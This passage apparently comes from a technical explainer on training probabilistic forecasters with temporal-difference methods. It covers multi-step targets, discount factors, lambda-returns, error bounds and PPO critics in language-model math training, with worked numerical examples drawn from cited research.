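Several features of the lock make one-step training look worse than it might for a forecaster. The one-step targets take the highest of several estimates, which can add an upward bias. Park and colleagues used double Q-learning, a standard correction, but did not measure how much bias remained. The values on the lock range over thousands of units, while a probability can be wrong by at most 1. The lock also has no chance events, so a long target is as precise as a short one.

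A forecaster can shorten its chain by using the forecast made n revisions later as the target. If that later forecast is right and the forecaster forgets nothing, the target still equals the current true probability on average, by the law of iterated expectations. Nobody has chosen a bad action between the two forecasts, so the second term in Xu and colleagues' formula is zero. In the bridge example, whatever happened between March and June is a fair sample of what can follow the evidence in March.

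Skipping ahead also makes the forecaster less dependent on the Markov assumption. In the new contractor example, a target from beyond the inspection comes from the same bridge, so it can include any delay that the contractor still causes. However, the forecaster pools less data, because only the part of the chain after the jump can be shared with other bridges.

Long jumps are also noisier. When forecasts are right, successive revisions are uncorrelated, so their variances add. If the forecast of 0.50 from the earlier example moves up or down by 0.05 each month, the forecast twelve months later has a variance of 0.03. Estimating the 0.50 with a standard error of 0.01 takes 300 twelve-month targets, compared with 25 one-month targets or 2,500 outcomes.

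Whether skipping reduces the final error depends on where the residuals come from. In a chain of 120 monthly revisions, residuals of 0.002 that all have the same sign add up to 0.24. Twelve-month targets shorten the chain to ten links, so the total falls to 0.02 if each link still has a residual of 0.002. Residuals from shared parameters or unfinished training may behave this way.

Shortening the chain does not reduce the error that comes from noisy labels. A twelve-month label has twelve times the variance of a one-month label, so with the same number of chains, each residual has twelve times the variance. There are a twelfth as many links, so the total variance is unchanged. This fits Cheikhi and Russo's finding that TD learning and outcome-only training give identical estimates when chains don't cross before the end. The networks on the clean lock had no label noise to average out, so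 those experiments tested long targets where they could help most.

Frost and colleagues' intensive-care model already uses targets that skip at least 24 hours ahead. Its results show that such targets can work on real events, but without a one-step version for comparison, we can't tell how much the skipping helped.

Longer jumps mean a longer wait for targets when a forecaster learns from live questions, but not when it learns from stored records of resolved ones. With monthly revisions and twelve-month targets, a forecast made in January has no target until the following January, and the latest twelve forecasts on every open question have no targets yet. For the question of whether the bridge will be demolished by 2066, ten yearly forecasts provide nine targets for one-step training but only five for five-year jumps.

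## What does discounting do to a forecast?

Discounting multiplies each forecast by a factor γ below 1 before using it as a target. This weakens every link in the chain of forecasts, whereas training each forecast toward one made many revisions later shortens the chain. *AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.99 and 0.995 as typical values of γ in reinforcement learning. Developers often choose such values to help training rather than to suit the task. According to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), neural networks generally perform more stably with a lower γ, even when the objective contains no discounting.

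### How much error gets through

With discounting, the step residual is the gap between F(t) and γ times the average next forecast. A residual k revisions ahead then reaches the present forecast multiplied by γ^k. If every residual equals ε, the accumulated error over H revisions is

ε(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(H−1)) = ε(1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ)

instead of Hε. However long the chain, the total stays below ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε when γ is 0.99. The same weakening makes the leaked errors that Penedones and colleagues studied fade sooner when γ is smaller.

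The outcome passes through the same links, so discounting turns a true probability of p into γ^H·p. The table shows both effects for γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.002, without limiting forecasts to between 0 and 1. Accumulated error is the difference between a method's forecast and the one it would give with no residuals.

| Revisions to the outcome | Accumulated error, no discount | Accumulated error, discounted | Discounted forecast when the truth is 0.80 |
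|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.024 | 0.023 | 0.71 |
| 60 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| 120 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 365 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.02 |

These figures discount the outcome as well as the forecasts. If the outcome is treated as an undiscounted reward, as in the update rule, each forecast has one fewer factor of γ, and the forecast at 120 revisions is 0.242 instead of 0.240.

Suppose an event has a probability of 0.80 and every residual is −0.002. With 120 revisions, the program forecasts 0.56 without discounting and 0.10 with it. Discounting removes 0.10 of the accumulated error but also lowers the forecast by 0.56, for a net drop of 0.46.

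When constant residuals make forecasts too low, discounting always moves them further from the truth, because it lowers them further. When residuals make forecasts too high, discounting can help. For an event with a probability of 0.10 and residuals of +0.002, the forecast is 0.34 without discounting and 0.17 with it. But the improvement comes partly from two opposite errors offsetting each other, so a developer who doesn't know whether the residuals are positive or negative can't rely on it.

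Discounting helps less when the residuals are random. Xu and colleagues show that the variance of the residuals' discounted sum levels off at σ²/(1 − γ²). In the example with 120 revisions, discounting reduces the typical error from 0.022 to 0.014, but it still turns a true probability of 0.80 into a forecast of 0.24.

### The chance of stopping first

A discounted forecast is the probability that the event happens before a random stopping time, not the probability that it happens at all. Suppose that at each revision there is a 1% chance that the exercise stops and the forecaster receives nothing. The exercise lasts through 120 revisions with probability 0.30, so the probability that it lasts and the event also happens is 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24.

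Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, show that lowering γ has the same effect as keeping the original γ and averaging the transition matrix with a matrix of zeros, which represents leaving the process. The conversion also works in the other direction. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022), a random time with a chance p of arriving at each step changes the discount factor from γ to (1 − p)γ.

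Discounted forecasts of an event and its opposite don't add up to 1. If the program gives 0.24 to the bridge opening on time, it gives 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06 to the bridge not opening on time. The missing 0.70 is the probability of stopping first.

Discounting can also give a less likely event a higher forecast than a more likely one. An event with a probability of 0.30 that resolves after ten revisions gets a forecast of 0.27, while one with a probability of 0.80 that resolves after 120 revisions gets 0.24. If a question can resolve early, its forecast also depends on when the event is likely to happen. With yearly revisions, a demolition in year 5 counts for 0.95 and one in year 40 for 0.67, so two bridges with the same chance of demolition by 2066 can get different forecasts.

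### Valuing the future less

People also discount because they prefer earlier benefits to later ones, but that preference doesn't affect how likely the benefits are. A city that wants to give less value to a distant bridge opening can multiply the benefit by its own discount factor and use the true probability of 0.80. If it uses the program's already discounted 0.24 instead, it discounts twice, and at the same rate the benefit gets a weight of 0.07.

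Discounting can also be used to change a model's behaviour. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it to shorten language models' reasoning, so the discount applies to each token, or piece of text, in the reasoning. When it applied to the whole response, accuracy on mathematics problems fell by about 0.5% to 1%, partly because the model sometimes shortened the answer too, for example by dropping zeros from long numbers. The shorter reasoning is intended, whereas a lower probability from a discounted forecaster is only a side effect of trying to limit errors.

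### Daily and monthly revisions

This side effect grows with how often the forecaster revises. A γ of 0.99 per revision leaves 89% of the outcome's weight after a year of monthly revisions, 59% after a year of weekly ones and 2.6% after a year of daily ones. With the same evidence, forecasters on these three schedules would report a true probability of 0.80 as 0.71, 0.47 and 0.02.

To avoid this, a developer can fix the discount per unit of calendar time. Gözel (2026), in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, does so in a control problem, setting the discount per step to

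γ = e^(−ρh)

where ρ is the discount rate per unit of time and h is the time between steps. A monthly γ of 0.99 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.12 per year, which gives a daily γ of 0.99967. If revisions come at irregular intervals, h is the actual gap before each one.

This makes the bias independent of the revision schedule, but the accumulated error still depends on it. The limit ε/(1 − γ) is 100ε for the monthly program and about 3,000ε for the daily one. The daily program therefore accumulates more error over the same period unless its residuals are about a thirtieth as large as the monthly program's.

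### Dividing by the discount

If the resolution date is fixed, H is known, and the program can divide its forecast by γ^H to turn 0.24 back into 0.80. Dividing by γ^H, which is 0.30 here, also raises the accumulated error from 0.14 to 0.47, almost twice the error of 0.24 that would have accumulated without discounting.

The division multiplies a residual j revisions before the outcome by 1/γ^j. The earliest residual in the chain of 120 therefore becomes 3.3 times as large, while the last one barely changes. The result is better if the residuals shrink with the discounted forecasts. If they shrink in exact proportion, the division restores the original error of 0.24. The program gains nothing from discounting in either case.

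### Pulling toward a base rate

Ordinary discounting pulls forecasts toward zero, which is a poor guess for most questions. A developer could pull them toward a base rate b instead, the share of similar questions that resolved as yes. The target becomes

γF′ + (1 − γ)b

where F′ is the next forecast. Applying the same rule at every link gives a first forecast of

γ^H·p + (1 − γ^H)·b

With p = 0.80, b = 0.10, γ = 0.99 and H = 100, this is 0.366 × 0.80 + 0.634 × 0.10 = 0.36. Ordinary discounting would give 0.29. In the stopping-time interpretation, if the exercise stops early, the question is now decided by a random draw that comes up yes with probability b. Forecasts of an event and its opposite again add up to 1, provided the opposite has a base rate of 1 − b.

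Residuals accumulate as they do under ordinary discounting, up to the same limit. The bias is now (1 − γ^H)(b − p), which averages to zero over a set of questions if b is their average probability and they all have the same H. The program then gets the overall share of yes answers right but keeps its early forecasts too close to that share. Correcting this bias would again require dividing by γ^H, with the same effect on the error.

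### When the bias is worth accepting

Anchoring to a base rate b lowers the mean squared error only if the true probabilities don't vary too much around b. If their standard deviation around b is τ, anchoring adds (1 − γ^H)²τ² to the error and reduces the part that comes from residuals. The table gives the largest τ at which anchoring lowers the total error, for 120 revisions and residuals of size 0.002. These values hold if b is correct and the residuals are unrelated to the true probabilities.

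| γ | Residuals with the same sign | Residuals with random signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.71 | 0.064 |
| 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.025 |
| 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.021 |

If half the questions have a probability of 0.05 and half 0.15, τ is 0.05. A γ of 0.99 then helps if the residuals tend to have the same sign but hurts if their signs are random. If the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.80 instead, τ is 0.30, and a γ of 0.99 hurts in both cases.

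A slight discount is easier to justify because, as γ approaches 1, the squared bias shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)², but the saving shrinks only in proportion to 1 − γ. Since τ cannot exceed 0.5 for probabilities, a γ of 0.999 always gives a net benefit when the residuals have the same sign, but it reduces their total only from 0.24 to 0.23. A wrong base rate also reduces the benefit. If b is 0.10 too high, a γ of 0.99 raises every forecast made 120 revisions ahead by 0.07.

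### Discounting as regularisation

Statisticians call a deliberate bias of this kind regularisation: it makes a model fit its data less closely so that the model copies less of the noise. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the description is exact for TD learning. Lowering the discount factor from γₑ, the one in the task, to γ produces the same updates as keeping γₑ and adding a penalty of

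[(γₑ − γ)/(2γ)] × V(s)²

once the rewards and the step size have been rescaled. The penalty pulls every estimate toward zero. A target anchored to a base rate is ordinary discounting applied to F − b, so the same proof gives a penalty on (F − b)², which pulls forecasts toward b.

Amit and colleagues tested the effect on 1,000 randomly generated problems, each a four-by-four grid with random rewards. The program estimated the value of each square under a fixed way of moving around the grid, with γₑ = 0.99. When it had few recorded walks, training with a lower γ substantially reduced the value error. An ordinary penalty on the size of the parameters worked about as well. Both helped more when the data covered the grid evenly and when a walk's starting point influenced its later positions for a long time.

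This evidence is the most relevant to a forecaster because it concerns the accuracy of estimates, with no actions to choose. But the grids could give rewards along the way, so a short horizon still captured part of the true value. A yes-or-no question has only one reward, at the end of the chain, and discounting reduces it at every link.

Amit and colleagues also trained simulated robots on at most 200,000 steps and measured their total undiscounted reward. The best γ was around 0.99 with 200,000 steps, and lower values generally did better with fewer steps.

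### Choosing actions with a short horizon

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues had found a similar pattern in planning in an earlier paper, *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015). They separated the γ that a program uses for planning from the γ that defines success. They generated 1,000 random decision problems, each with ten situations and two actions, and gave the program 5, 10, 20 or 50 short records from which to estimate each problem. They always judged the plans with a γ of 0.99.

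The loss was U-shaped in γ, and an intermediate γ gave the best plans. On average, the best γ rose with more data but stayed below about 0.65 even with 50 records. Jiang and colleagues explain this by proving that a lower γ reduces the number of plans that could be optimal, which leaves fewer ways to fit a plan to noise.

A forecaster can't use these values of γ. A plan depends only on which action has the highest value, so it can be right even when every value is far too low. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2024) argues that short horizons may be particularly useful when a program sees only part of the situation. In its theory, though, the bias from a short horizon depends on how much actions change what happens next. If actions change nothing, a program can plan just as well with γ = 0. A forecaster's actions change nothing either, yet with γ = 0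 it would give every event a probability of zero.

A lower discount factor does not always help, even when a program chooses actions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), programs learned to adjust a search algorithm's settings. With one reward design, discount factors of 0.9998 and 1 were the most reliable on three of four problem sizes, but with another, higher values tended to do worse.

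### Setting γ from data

A fixed γ has the same effect however much data arrives. After a million resolved questions, the program with a γ of 0.99 would still report 0.80 as 0.24 at 120 revisions. Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez found a related flaw in planning, where a lower γ acts like a prior belief that gets stronger where there is more data. Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024) also describe this as an unintended consequence in *Rethinking Discount Regularization*. A prior should have less influence as evidence accumulates, so a developer who discounts needs to raise γ as more questions resolve.

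The training loss can't show how far to raise γ. A program that forecasts zero everywhere before the outcome has no residuals there at any γ, and a lower γ makes the target depend less on later forecasts. Wang and colleagues had a network set γ between 0.9 and 0.999 for each situation in a simulated robot task. When they trained it to reduce the squared TD error, it set γ near 0.911 almost everywhere. A version that set γ by its TD error on held-out data also set it low, at 0.9, in all three tasks they reported. On a simulated humanoid, its reward was 616, compared with 5,371 for a fixed γ of 0.99.

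The paper's method chooses γ so that the one-step target matches a target built from five recorded rewards and a later estimate. It scored 6,908 on the humanoid task. It also did better than a fixed γ equal to the method's average γ, so the benefit came from varying γ between situations. For a yes-or-no question, however, those five rewards are usually all zero, so the method would be comparing two of the program's own forecasts.

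Jiang and colleagues' cross-validation suits a forecaster better. They planned with each γ on part of the data and judged the plans on the rest using the task's own γ. This gave losses close to those of the best fixed γ for every amount of data. A forecaster can do the same by training with several values of γ and scoring the forecasts against the undiscounted outcomes of held-out questions. Those questions need chains of revisions as long as the ones the forecaster will face, because a γ that does little harm over 12 revisions can remove most of a forecast over 120.

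## How much of the real outcome should each target contain?

Discounting reduces the outcome's weight without giving that weight to anything else, so it pulls forecasts toward zero. A lambda-return avoids this by using a target that averages all the later forecasts and the outcome, with weights that add up to 1. The weights depend on λ, which ranges from 0 for one-step training to 1 for outcome-only training, as in Sutton's random-walk experiments.

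### Weights on the later forecasts

For a question with a single outcome Y and no discounting, the lambda-return for a forecast made H revisions before the outcome is

(1 − λ)[F(t + 1) + λF(t + 2) + … + λ^(H−2)F(t + H − 1)] + λ^(H−1)Y

The next forecast has a weight of 1 − λ, and each forecast after it has λ times the weight of the one before. The outcome gets whatever weight remains. With λ = 0.5, the target for the March forecast in the bridge example is

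0.5 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.35 + 0.125 × 0.80 + 0.125 × 1 = 0.5125

A program can calculate all the targets in one pass, working backwards from the outcome, because each target equals (1 − λ) times the next forecast plus λ times the next target.

| Date | Forecast | Target, λ = 0 | Target, λ = 0.5 | Target, λ = 0.9 | Target, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.5125 | 0.865 | 1 |
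| 1 April | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.625 | 0.917 | 1 |
| 1 May | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 1 June | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One-step training lowered the April forecast even though the bridge opened. At λ = 0.5 the April target is 0.625, so training raises it.

The outcome's weight, λ^(H−1), shrinks quickly in a long chain. For a forecast 120 revisions before the outcome, the weight is 0.2% at λ = 0.95 and 30% at λ = 0.99. For the outcome to get half the weight, λ must be about 0.994.

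Training can start before the outcome arrives. Sutton's TD(λ) applies each change in the forecast to all the earlier forecasts, multiplying it by λ for each additional step back. With λ = 0.5, the June forecast's rise of 0.45 adds 0.45 to the May target, half of that to the April target and a quarter to the March target.

Until the question resolves, the weight reserved for the outcome goes to the latest forecast, so raising λ can't add any of the outcome to the target. On 1 June, the March target at λ = 0.5 is 0.4875, with a quarter of the weight on the June forecast. At λ = 1, the target is the June forecast, 0.80. For the bridge that may be demolished before 2066, ten yearly forecasts at λ = 1 produce nine targets, all equal to the tenth forecast.

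### Less accumulated error, more noise

Suppose one forecast is stuck 0.20 too high, every chain passes through it, and all the other forecasts match their average targets. With one-step targets, every earlier forecast is also 0.20 too high. With lambda-returns, the target for the forecast just before the stuck one gives the stuck forecast a weight of only 1 − λ and takes the rest from later forecasts and the real outcome. At λ = 0.9, that forecast and every earlier one are therefore 0.02 too high.

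The same rule gives the total when every forecast misses its average target by the same amount m. The first forecast has its own error of m and a share 1 − λ of each of the others:

m × [1 + (H − 1)(1 − λ)]

The expression in brackets is the effective number of links over which error accumulates. It equals H at λ = 0 and 1 at λ = 1.

A higher λ also makes the target noisier. When forecasts are right, successive revisions are uncorrelated, so the variance of the lambda-return is the sum of the revisions' variances, weighted by 1, λ², λ⁴ and so on. The table applies both rules to the first of 120 forecasts, assuming that m is 0.002, the event's probability is 0.50, and each revision contributes an equal share of the outcome's variance of 0.25.

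| λ | Weight of the outcome | Accumulated error | Variance of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.002 |
| 0.9 | 0.0004% | 0.026 | 0.011 |
| 0.95 | 0.2% | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| 0.99 | 30% | 0.004 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.002 | 0.25 |

At λ = 0.95, the outcome has almost no direct weight, but the accumulated error is 17 times smaller than with one-step targets. The typical target lies about 20 revisions ahead, so errors pass through about seven links instead of 120. The target's variance is still less than a tenth of the outcome's. Under these assumptions, a moderate λ removes most of the accumulated error and adds little noise.

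The assumption that forecasts miss their targets by the same amount at every λ is weak. A higher λ makes targets noisier, and noisier targets need more data to average out, so a program with few chains may miss them by more. Like fixed multi-step targets, a higher λ also loses some of the benefit of pooling data where chains cross.

### An upper limit on the error

A well-known theorem also favours a high λ. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, studied forecasts that are linear in the parameters, meaning weighted sums of fixed features of the situation. They proved that training with a lambda-return converges, and that the final error is at most

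(1 − γλ)/(1 − γ)

times the smallest error that any setting of the parameters could achieve. The error here is a root mean square in which each situation counts according to how often the chain visits it. The theorem requires a discount factor γ below 1 and on-policy data, which means that the training data visit situations in the same proportions as the real chain.

Bertsekas, Borkar and Nedich, in *Improved Temporal Difference Methods with Linear Function Approximation*, give a short proof that follows an error through one round of training. It starts with the average over next situations. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so this step can't enlarge the root-mean-square error. The proof depends on weighting situations by how often the chain visits them.

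Discounting then shrinks an error n steps ahead by γⁿ. Averaging over n with the lambda-return's weights gives a total factor of

κ = γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ)

Finally, the program fits its linear forecasts to these targets, and a least-squares fit can't enlarge the difference between two sets of targets. Let B be the smallest achievable error and E the error at which training settles. E is at most B plus the part of E that comes back through the targets, so E ≤ B + κE. Solving for E gives E ≤ B/(1 − κ), the limit in the theorem.

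The same steps give a stricter limit. The error left by a least-squares fit is at right angles to every linear forecast, so by Pythagoras's theorem E² ≤ B² + κ²E², and therefore E ≤ B/√(1 − κ²). The table compares the two limits for γ = 0.99, as multiples of B.

| λ | Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's limit | Stricter limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 7.1 |
| 0.9 | 10.9 | 2.4 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

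Under the theorem's conditions, the error therefore can't be 100 times the smallest achievable one. The actual error may be far below the upper limit. If some setting of the parameters gives exactly the right forecasts, B is zero and training finds those forecasts at any λ. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy acknowledge that their result is only a bound, but they think it strongly suggests that higher values of λ give more accurate forecasts.

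Neither limit is finite at γ = 1 unless λ is also 1, because the theorem concerns chains that never end. A chain of forecasts about a real event ends, so its length limits the error instead. The two results have the same source. If every forecast in an endless discounted chain misses its target by m, the accumulated error is m(1 − γλ)/(1 − γ), which is the discounted version of the expression in brackets above.

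The theorem describes where training settles with unlimited data, so it leaves out noise. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy cite many experiments, going back to Sutton's, in which a λ below 1 made learning much faster.

### Changing λ during training

*"Bias-Variance" Error Bounds for Temporal Difference Updates*, by Kearns and Singh, proved the first rigorous upper bounds on TD learning's error as a function of the amount of data. The bounds fall exponentially toward a floor, and both the rate and the floor depend strongly on λ. Kearns and Singh used these bounds to derive schedules that change λ during training and should do better than any fixed value. Their experiments gave preliminary support for this.

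Their analysis covers a variant called phased TD. *A Greedy Approach to Adapting the Trace Parameter for Temporal Difference Learning* (2016) describes how to use their limits to set a new λ for each phase.

A simplified target shows why the best λ changes. Suppose the target gives a weight w to the outcome and 1 − w to a later forecast that is always wrong by b. If the program averages such targets over n chains and the true probability is p, the expected squared error is

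(1 − w)²b² + w²p(1 − p)/n

and the best weight for the outcome is

w = b²/[b² + p(1 − p)/n]

With p = 0.50 and 100 chains, the best weight on the real outcome, λ, is 94% when the later forecast is wrong by 0.20, 50% when it is wrong by 0.05, and 4% when it is wrong by 0.01. If each phase of training uses 100 new chains, a program should therefore start with a high λ and lower it as its later forecasts improve.

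If an error of b = 0.05 comes from shared parameters and never shrinks, more data instead raises the best weight for the outcome, from 50% with 100 chains to 99% with 10,000. But in practice, a developer doesn't know b and needs outcomes to estimate it.

### Critics for language models

Some of the longest chains on which developers have tried different values of λ come from training language models to solve math problems. A critic forecasts the final reward after each token, so an 8,192-token answer produces a chain of 8,192 forecasts. With γ = 1, a λ of 0.95 reduces this to about 411 effective links, and a λ of 0.99 to about 83.

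Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training method, uses λ both to build the critic's targets and to train the policy, the model that writes the answers. To train the policy, PPO subtracts the critic's current forecast from a lambda-return to get each token's "advantage", and makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely. Only the critic's λ is relevant to a program that just forecasts events.

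Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found that PPO with λ = 0.95 for both purposes made a 32-billion-parameter model worse at mathematics. Its answers became much shorter soon after training began. The researchers identified two causes.

The first was the critic's starting point. The critic commonly starts as a copy of a reward model, which was trained to score only finished answers and tends to give unfinished ones lower scores. The critic's forecasts therefore rose as an answer got longer, whatever its quality. Each rise increased the advantages of the tokens before it, and these increases added up. If the forecast rises by m per token, an early token's advantage can be up to 20m too high at λ = 0.95. Tokens near the end have fewer rises ahead of them, so training favoured early tokens and the answers got shorter. The step residuals add up here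 because they are biased in the same direction, but that bias existed before the critic had trained on any of its own forecasts.

Yuan and colleagues call the other cause reward decay. At λ = 0.95, the final reward has a weight of only about 0.6% in the target for a token 100 places from the end, and practically none for a token 1,000 places away. The rest of the weight goes to the critic's later forecasts, so unlike discounting, this doesn't lower the values training should settle at. But the reward takes longer to affect the values of early tokens, and errors in the later forecasts affect them too.

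To fix this, they trained the critic on final rewards before training the policy, then kept the critic's λ at 1 while using a lower λ for the policy. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students.

| Version | Critic's λ | Policy's λ | AIME score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6 |
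| Pretrained critic, no separate λ | not stated | not stated | 29.4 |
| Pretrained critic, separate λ | 1 | 0.9 | 34.3 |
| Pretrained critic, separate λ | 1 | 0.95 | 41.3 |
| Pretrained critic, separate λ | 1 | 0.99 | 41.9 |
| Pretrained critic, separate λ | 1 | 1 | 29.4 |

The two fixes together raised the score from 5.6 to 41.9, but the table doesn't show how much of this gain came from the critic's λ. The version without a separate λ has the same AIME score as the version with λ = 1 for both critic and policy. The two versions also match on two other scores that Yuan and colleagues report and differ only on a programming score, at 9.9 against 8.4, so the version without a separate λ probably used λ = 1 throughout. If so, its critic already trained on final rewards, and the gain from 29.4 to 41.9 came from lowering the policy's λ.

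In *VAPO*, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) combined the same two fixes with five other changes and scored 60 on 2024 AIME problems. Without the pretrained critic the score was 11, and without a separate λ it was 33. They attribute the second drop to reward decay, which implies that the critic's λ was below 1 in that version. But they don't state its value, and the policy's λ may also have changed. *VAPO* normally adapts the policy's λ to the length of the answer, and removing only that feature lowered the score to 45.

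### Changing only the critic's λ

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) provides a cleaner test. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that the model could already solve, so a sound method should bring its success rate close to 100%. One comparison raised the critic's λ from 0.99 to 1, which made the final reward the critic's only target, and left the policy's λ at 0.99. With this change, training was faster and more stable, and scores on separate AIME problems were steadier.

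The bootstrapped critic looked better on the usual measure, explained variance, which is the share of the variation in the targets that the critic's forecasts account for. Qi and colleagues found that at λ = 0.99 it quickly approached 1, while the policy's training remained unstable. For a token 1,000 places from the end, the final reward has a weight of about 0.004% in such a target, and nearly all the rest consists of forecasts from a slightly older copy of the critic. The critic could match these without predicting the reward well. As with a small step residual, a close fit to bootstrapped targets is not evidence of accurate forecasts. Measuring explained variance against the final rewards avoids this problem.

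This comparison supports λ = 1 for a critic, but two features of the task make outcomes unusually good targets. The first is that the model can write thousands of new answers and a program can check them immediately, whereas a forecaster of real events may wait months for each outcome.

The other is that two different answers to a problem never arrive at the same situation, because the situation after each token is the entire text so far. A critic can still benefit from treating similar texts alike, but it can't pool data from exact matches. Forecasts about real events may gain more from a λ below 1 if different histories lead to equivalent situations.

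### The policy's λ

Results for the policy favour a λ slightly below 1. Qi and colleagues found that a fixed value of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but scores on the separate problems rose and then fell. A value of 1 avoided the fall but learned more slowly. The best compromise was a formula that *VAPO* had introduced, which sets λ by the answer's length L:

λ = 1 − 1/(αL)

For long answers, the final reward's weight in the first token's advantage is then about e^(−1/α), whatever the length. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) sets this weight directly, at 40% for an 8,192-token answer, which requires λ = 0.4^(1/8192), or about 0.99989. Averaged over two runs on a set of reasoning tasks, this value gave clearly higher rewards than λ = 1.

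| Choice of λ for the policy | λ at 8,192 tokens | Weight of the final reward at the first token |
|---|---|---|
| VAPO, α = 0.05 | 0.9976 | 0.0000002% |
| Qi and colleagues, α = 0.4 | 0.9997 | 8% |
| Venkatraman and colleagues | 0.99989 | 40% |
| No bootstrapping | 1 | 100% |

These values are all close to 1, but they give the final reward very different weights. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that earlier studies often compared λ = 1 only with much lower values, such as 0.95, and so could have missed the useful range. To avoid the same problem with forecasts, a developer testing λ on chains of 120 revisions should choose values by the weight they give the outcome. For example, weights of 10%, 50% and 90% correspond to λ values of about 0.981, 0.994 and 0.9991.

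But none of this is direct evidence for bootstrapping a forecaster's own targets. Qi and colleagues and *VAPO* recommend methods that keep the critic's λ at 1, and Venkatraman and colleagues leave separating the effects of the two λs to future work. Yuan and colleagues suggest that noise affects the critic less than the policy because the critic fits an average to its targets, whereas noise in the advantages directly disturbs the policy.

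### Errors that remain at λ = 1

Training a critic on final rewards keeps its own errors out of its training targets, but the critic may still be inaccurate. In *Le Critique*, ordinary critics trained this way (λ = 1) led to worse results on Sudoku than a baseline that averaged the rewards of other answers to the same puzzle, though they led to better results on another set of tasks.

In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured forecast error more directly. They kept the policy fixed and trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on its final rewards. To estimate the true chance of success from a partial answer, they had the policy finish that answer several times and averaged the rewards. The critics' errors were similar at every size but varied widely across ten training runs at each size.

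In one comparison, an ordinary critic had a mean squared error of 0.067, or a typical error of about 0.26 in a forecast between 0 and 1. Part of this error comes from noise in the estimated chances of success. A critic that wrote out its reasoning before forecasting had a mean squared error of 0.053, or a typical error of about 0.23, and critics of this kind improved as they got larger. Shan and colleagues argue that an ordinary critic can't do enough computation in a single pass to judge a partial solution.

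A policy trained with the ordinary critic averaged 50.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 51.9% for one trained with the reasoning critic and 50.2% for a method without a critic. Both critics were trained at λ = 1, so the difference between their results came from how well they could use the evidence.

### When part of the past is hidden

Bootstrapping also goes wrong when a later forecast lacks information that still matters. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the bridge program's records mention a change of contractor only in the month it happens. Bridges with a new contractor open on time half the time, so the correct forecast in that month is 0.50. For the next k revisions, the program has no record of the change, and its forecasts for these bridges average 0.75, the on-time rate for all similar bridges. After that, delays become visible and the average returns to 0.50.

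The forecasts made while the change is hidden have a total weight of 1 − λ^k in the lambda-return. The average target for the month of the change is therefore

0.75 − 0.25λ^k

| λ | Target if the effect is hidden for 3 revisions | Target if it is hidden for 30 revisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

To keep the target within 0.05 of the correct value, λ must be at least 0.93 if the effect is hidden for three revisions and 0.993 if it is hidden for 30.

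Gözel calculated the effect exactly in a control problem. A controller has to keep a visible quantity near zero while a hidden quantity disturbs it, and the critic receives only the visible one as input. The critic's formula can represent the true values exactly. But with one-step targets and the controller at its best setting, the critic's estimate of how sharply future cost rises as the visible quantity moves away from zero was 15 times too high. The hidden quantity makes large deviations persist, and the critic can only model this persistence as an effect of the deviations themselves.

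The critic's error then causes the controller to settle on corrections that are far too strong. The table compares its performance with that of the best controller that uses only the current visible value.

| λ | Extra cost where training settles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 33% |
| 0.984 | 23% |
| 0.99 | 1.5% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% |

Nearly all the improvement comes between λ = 0.98 and 0.99, but that range is specific to this problem. At λ = 0.97, the extra error is 29.6% in the original problem but only 3.9% if the hidden quantity's influence fades twice as fast. Across nine versions of the problem, the extra error had halved by the time the lambda-return's average look-ahead reached 1.9 to 3.4 times the hidden quantity's typical memory. Gözel treats this as a rule of thumb.

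Results with neural networks were broadly similar. In the median of five runs, the penalty was about 45% at λ = 0.9 and 6% at λ = 0.99. Giving the networks the last 32 observations, which contained the information needed to estimate the hidden quantity, hardly helped at λ = 0.9, where the penalty was still 44%. These observations had helped in shorter training runs with an earlier implementation, so the result may not hold in general. Gözel also tested only one family of problems and did not use neural networks to check the prediction for λ = 0.97.

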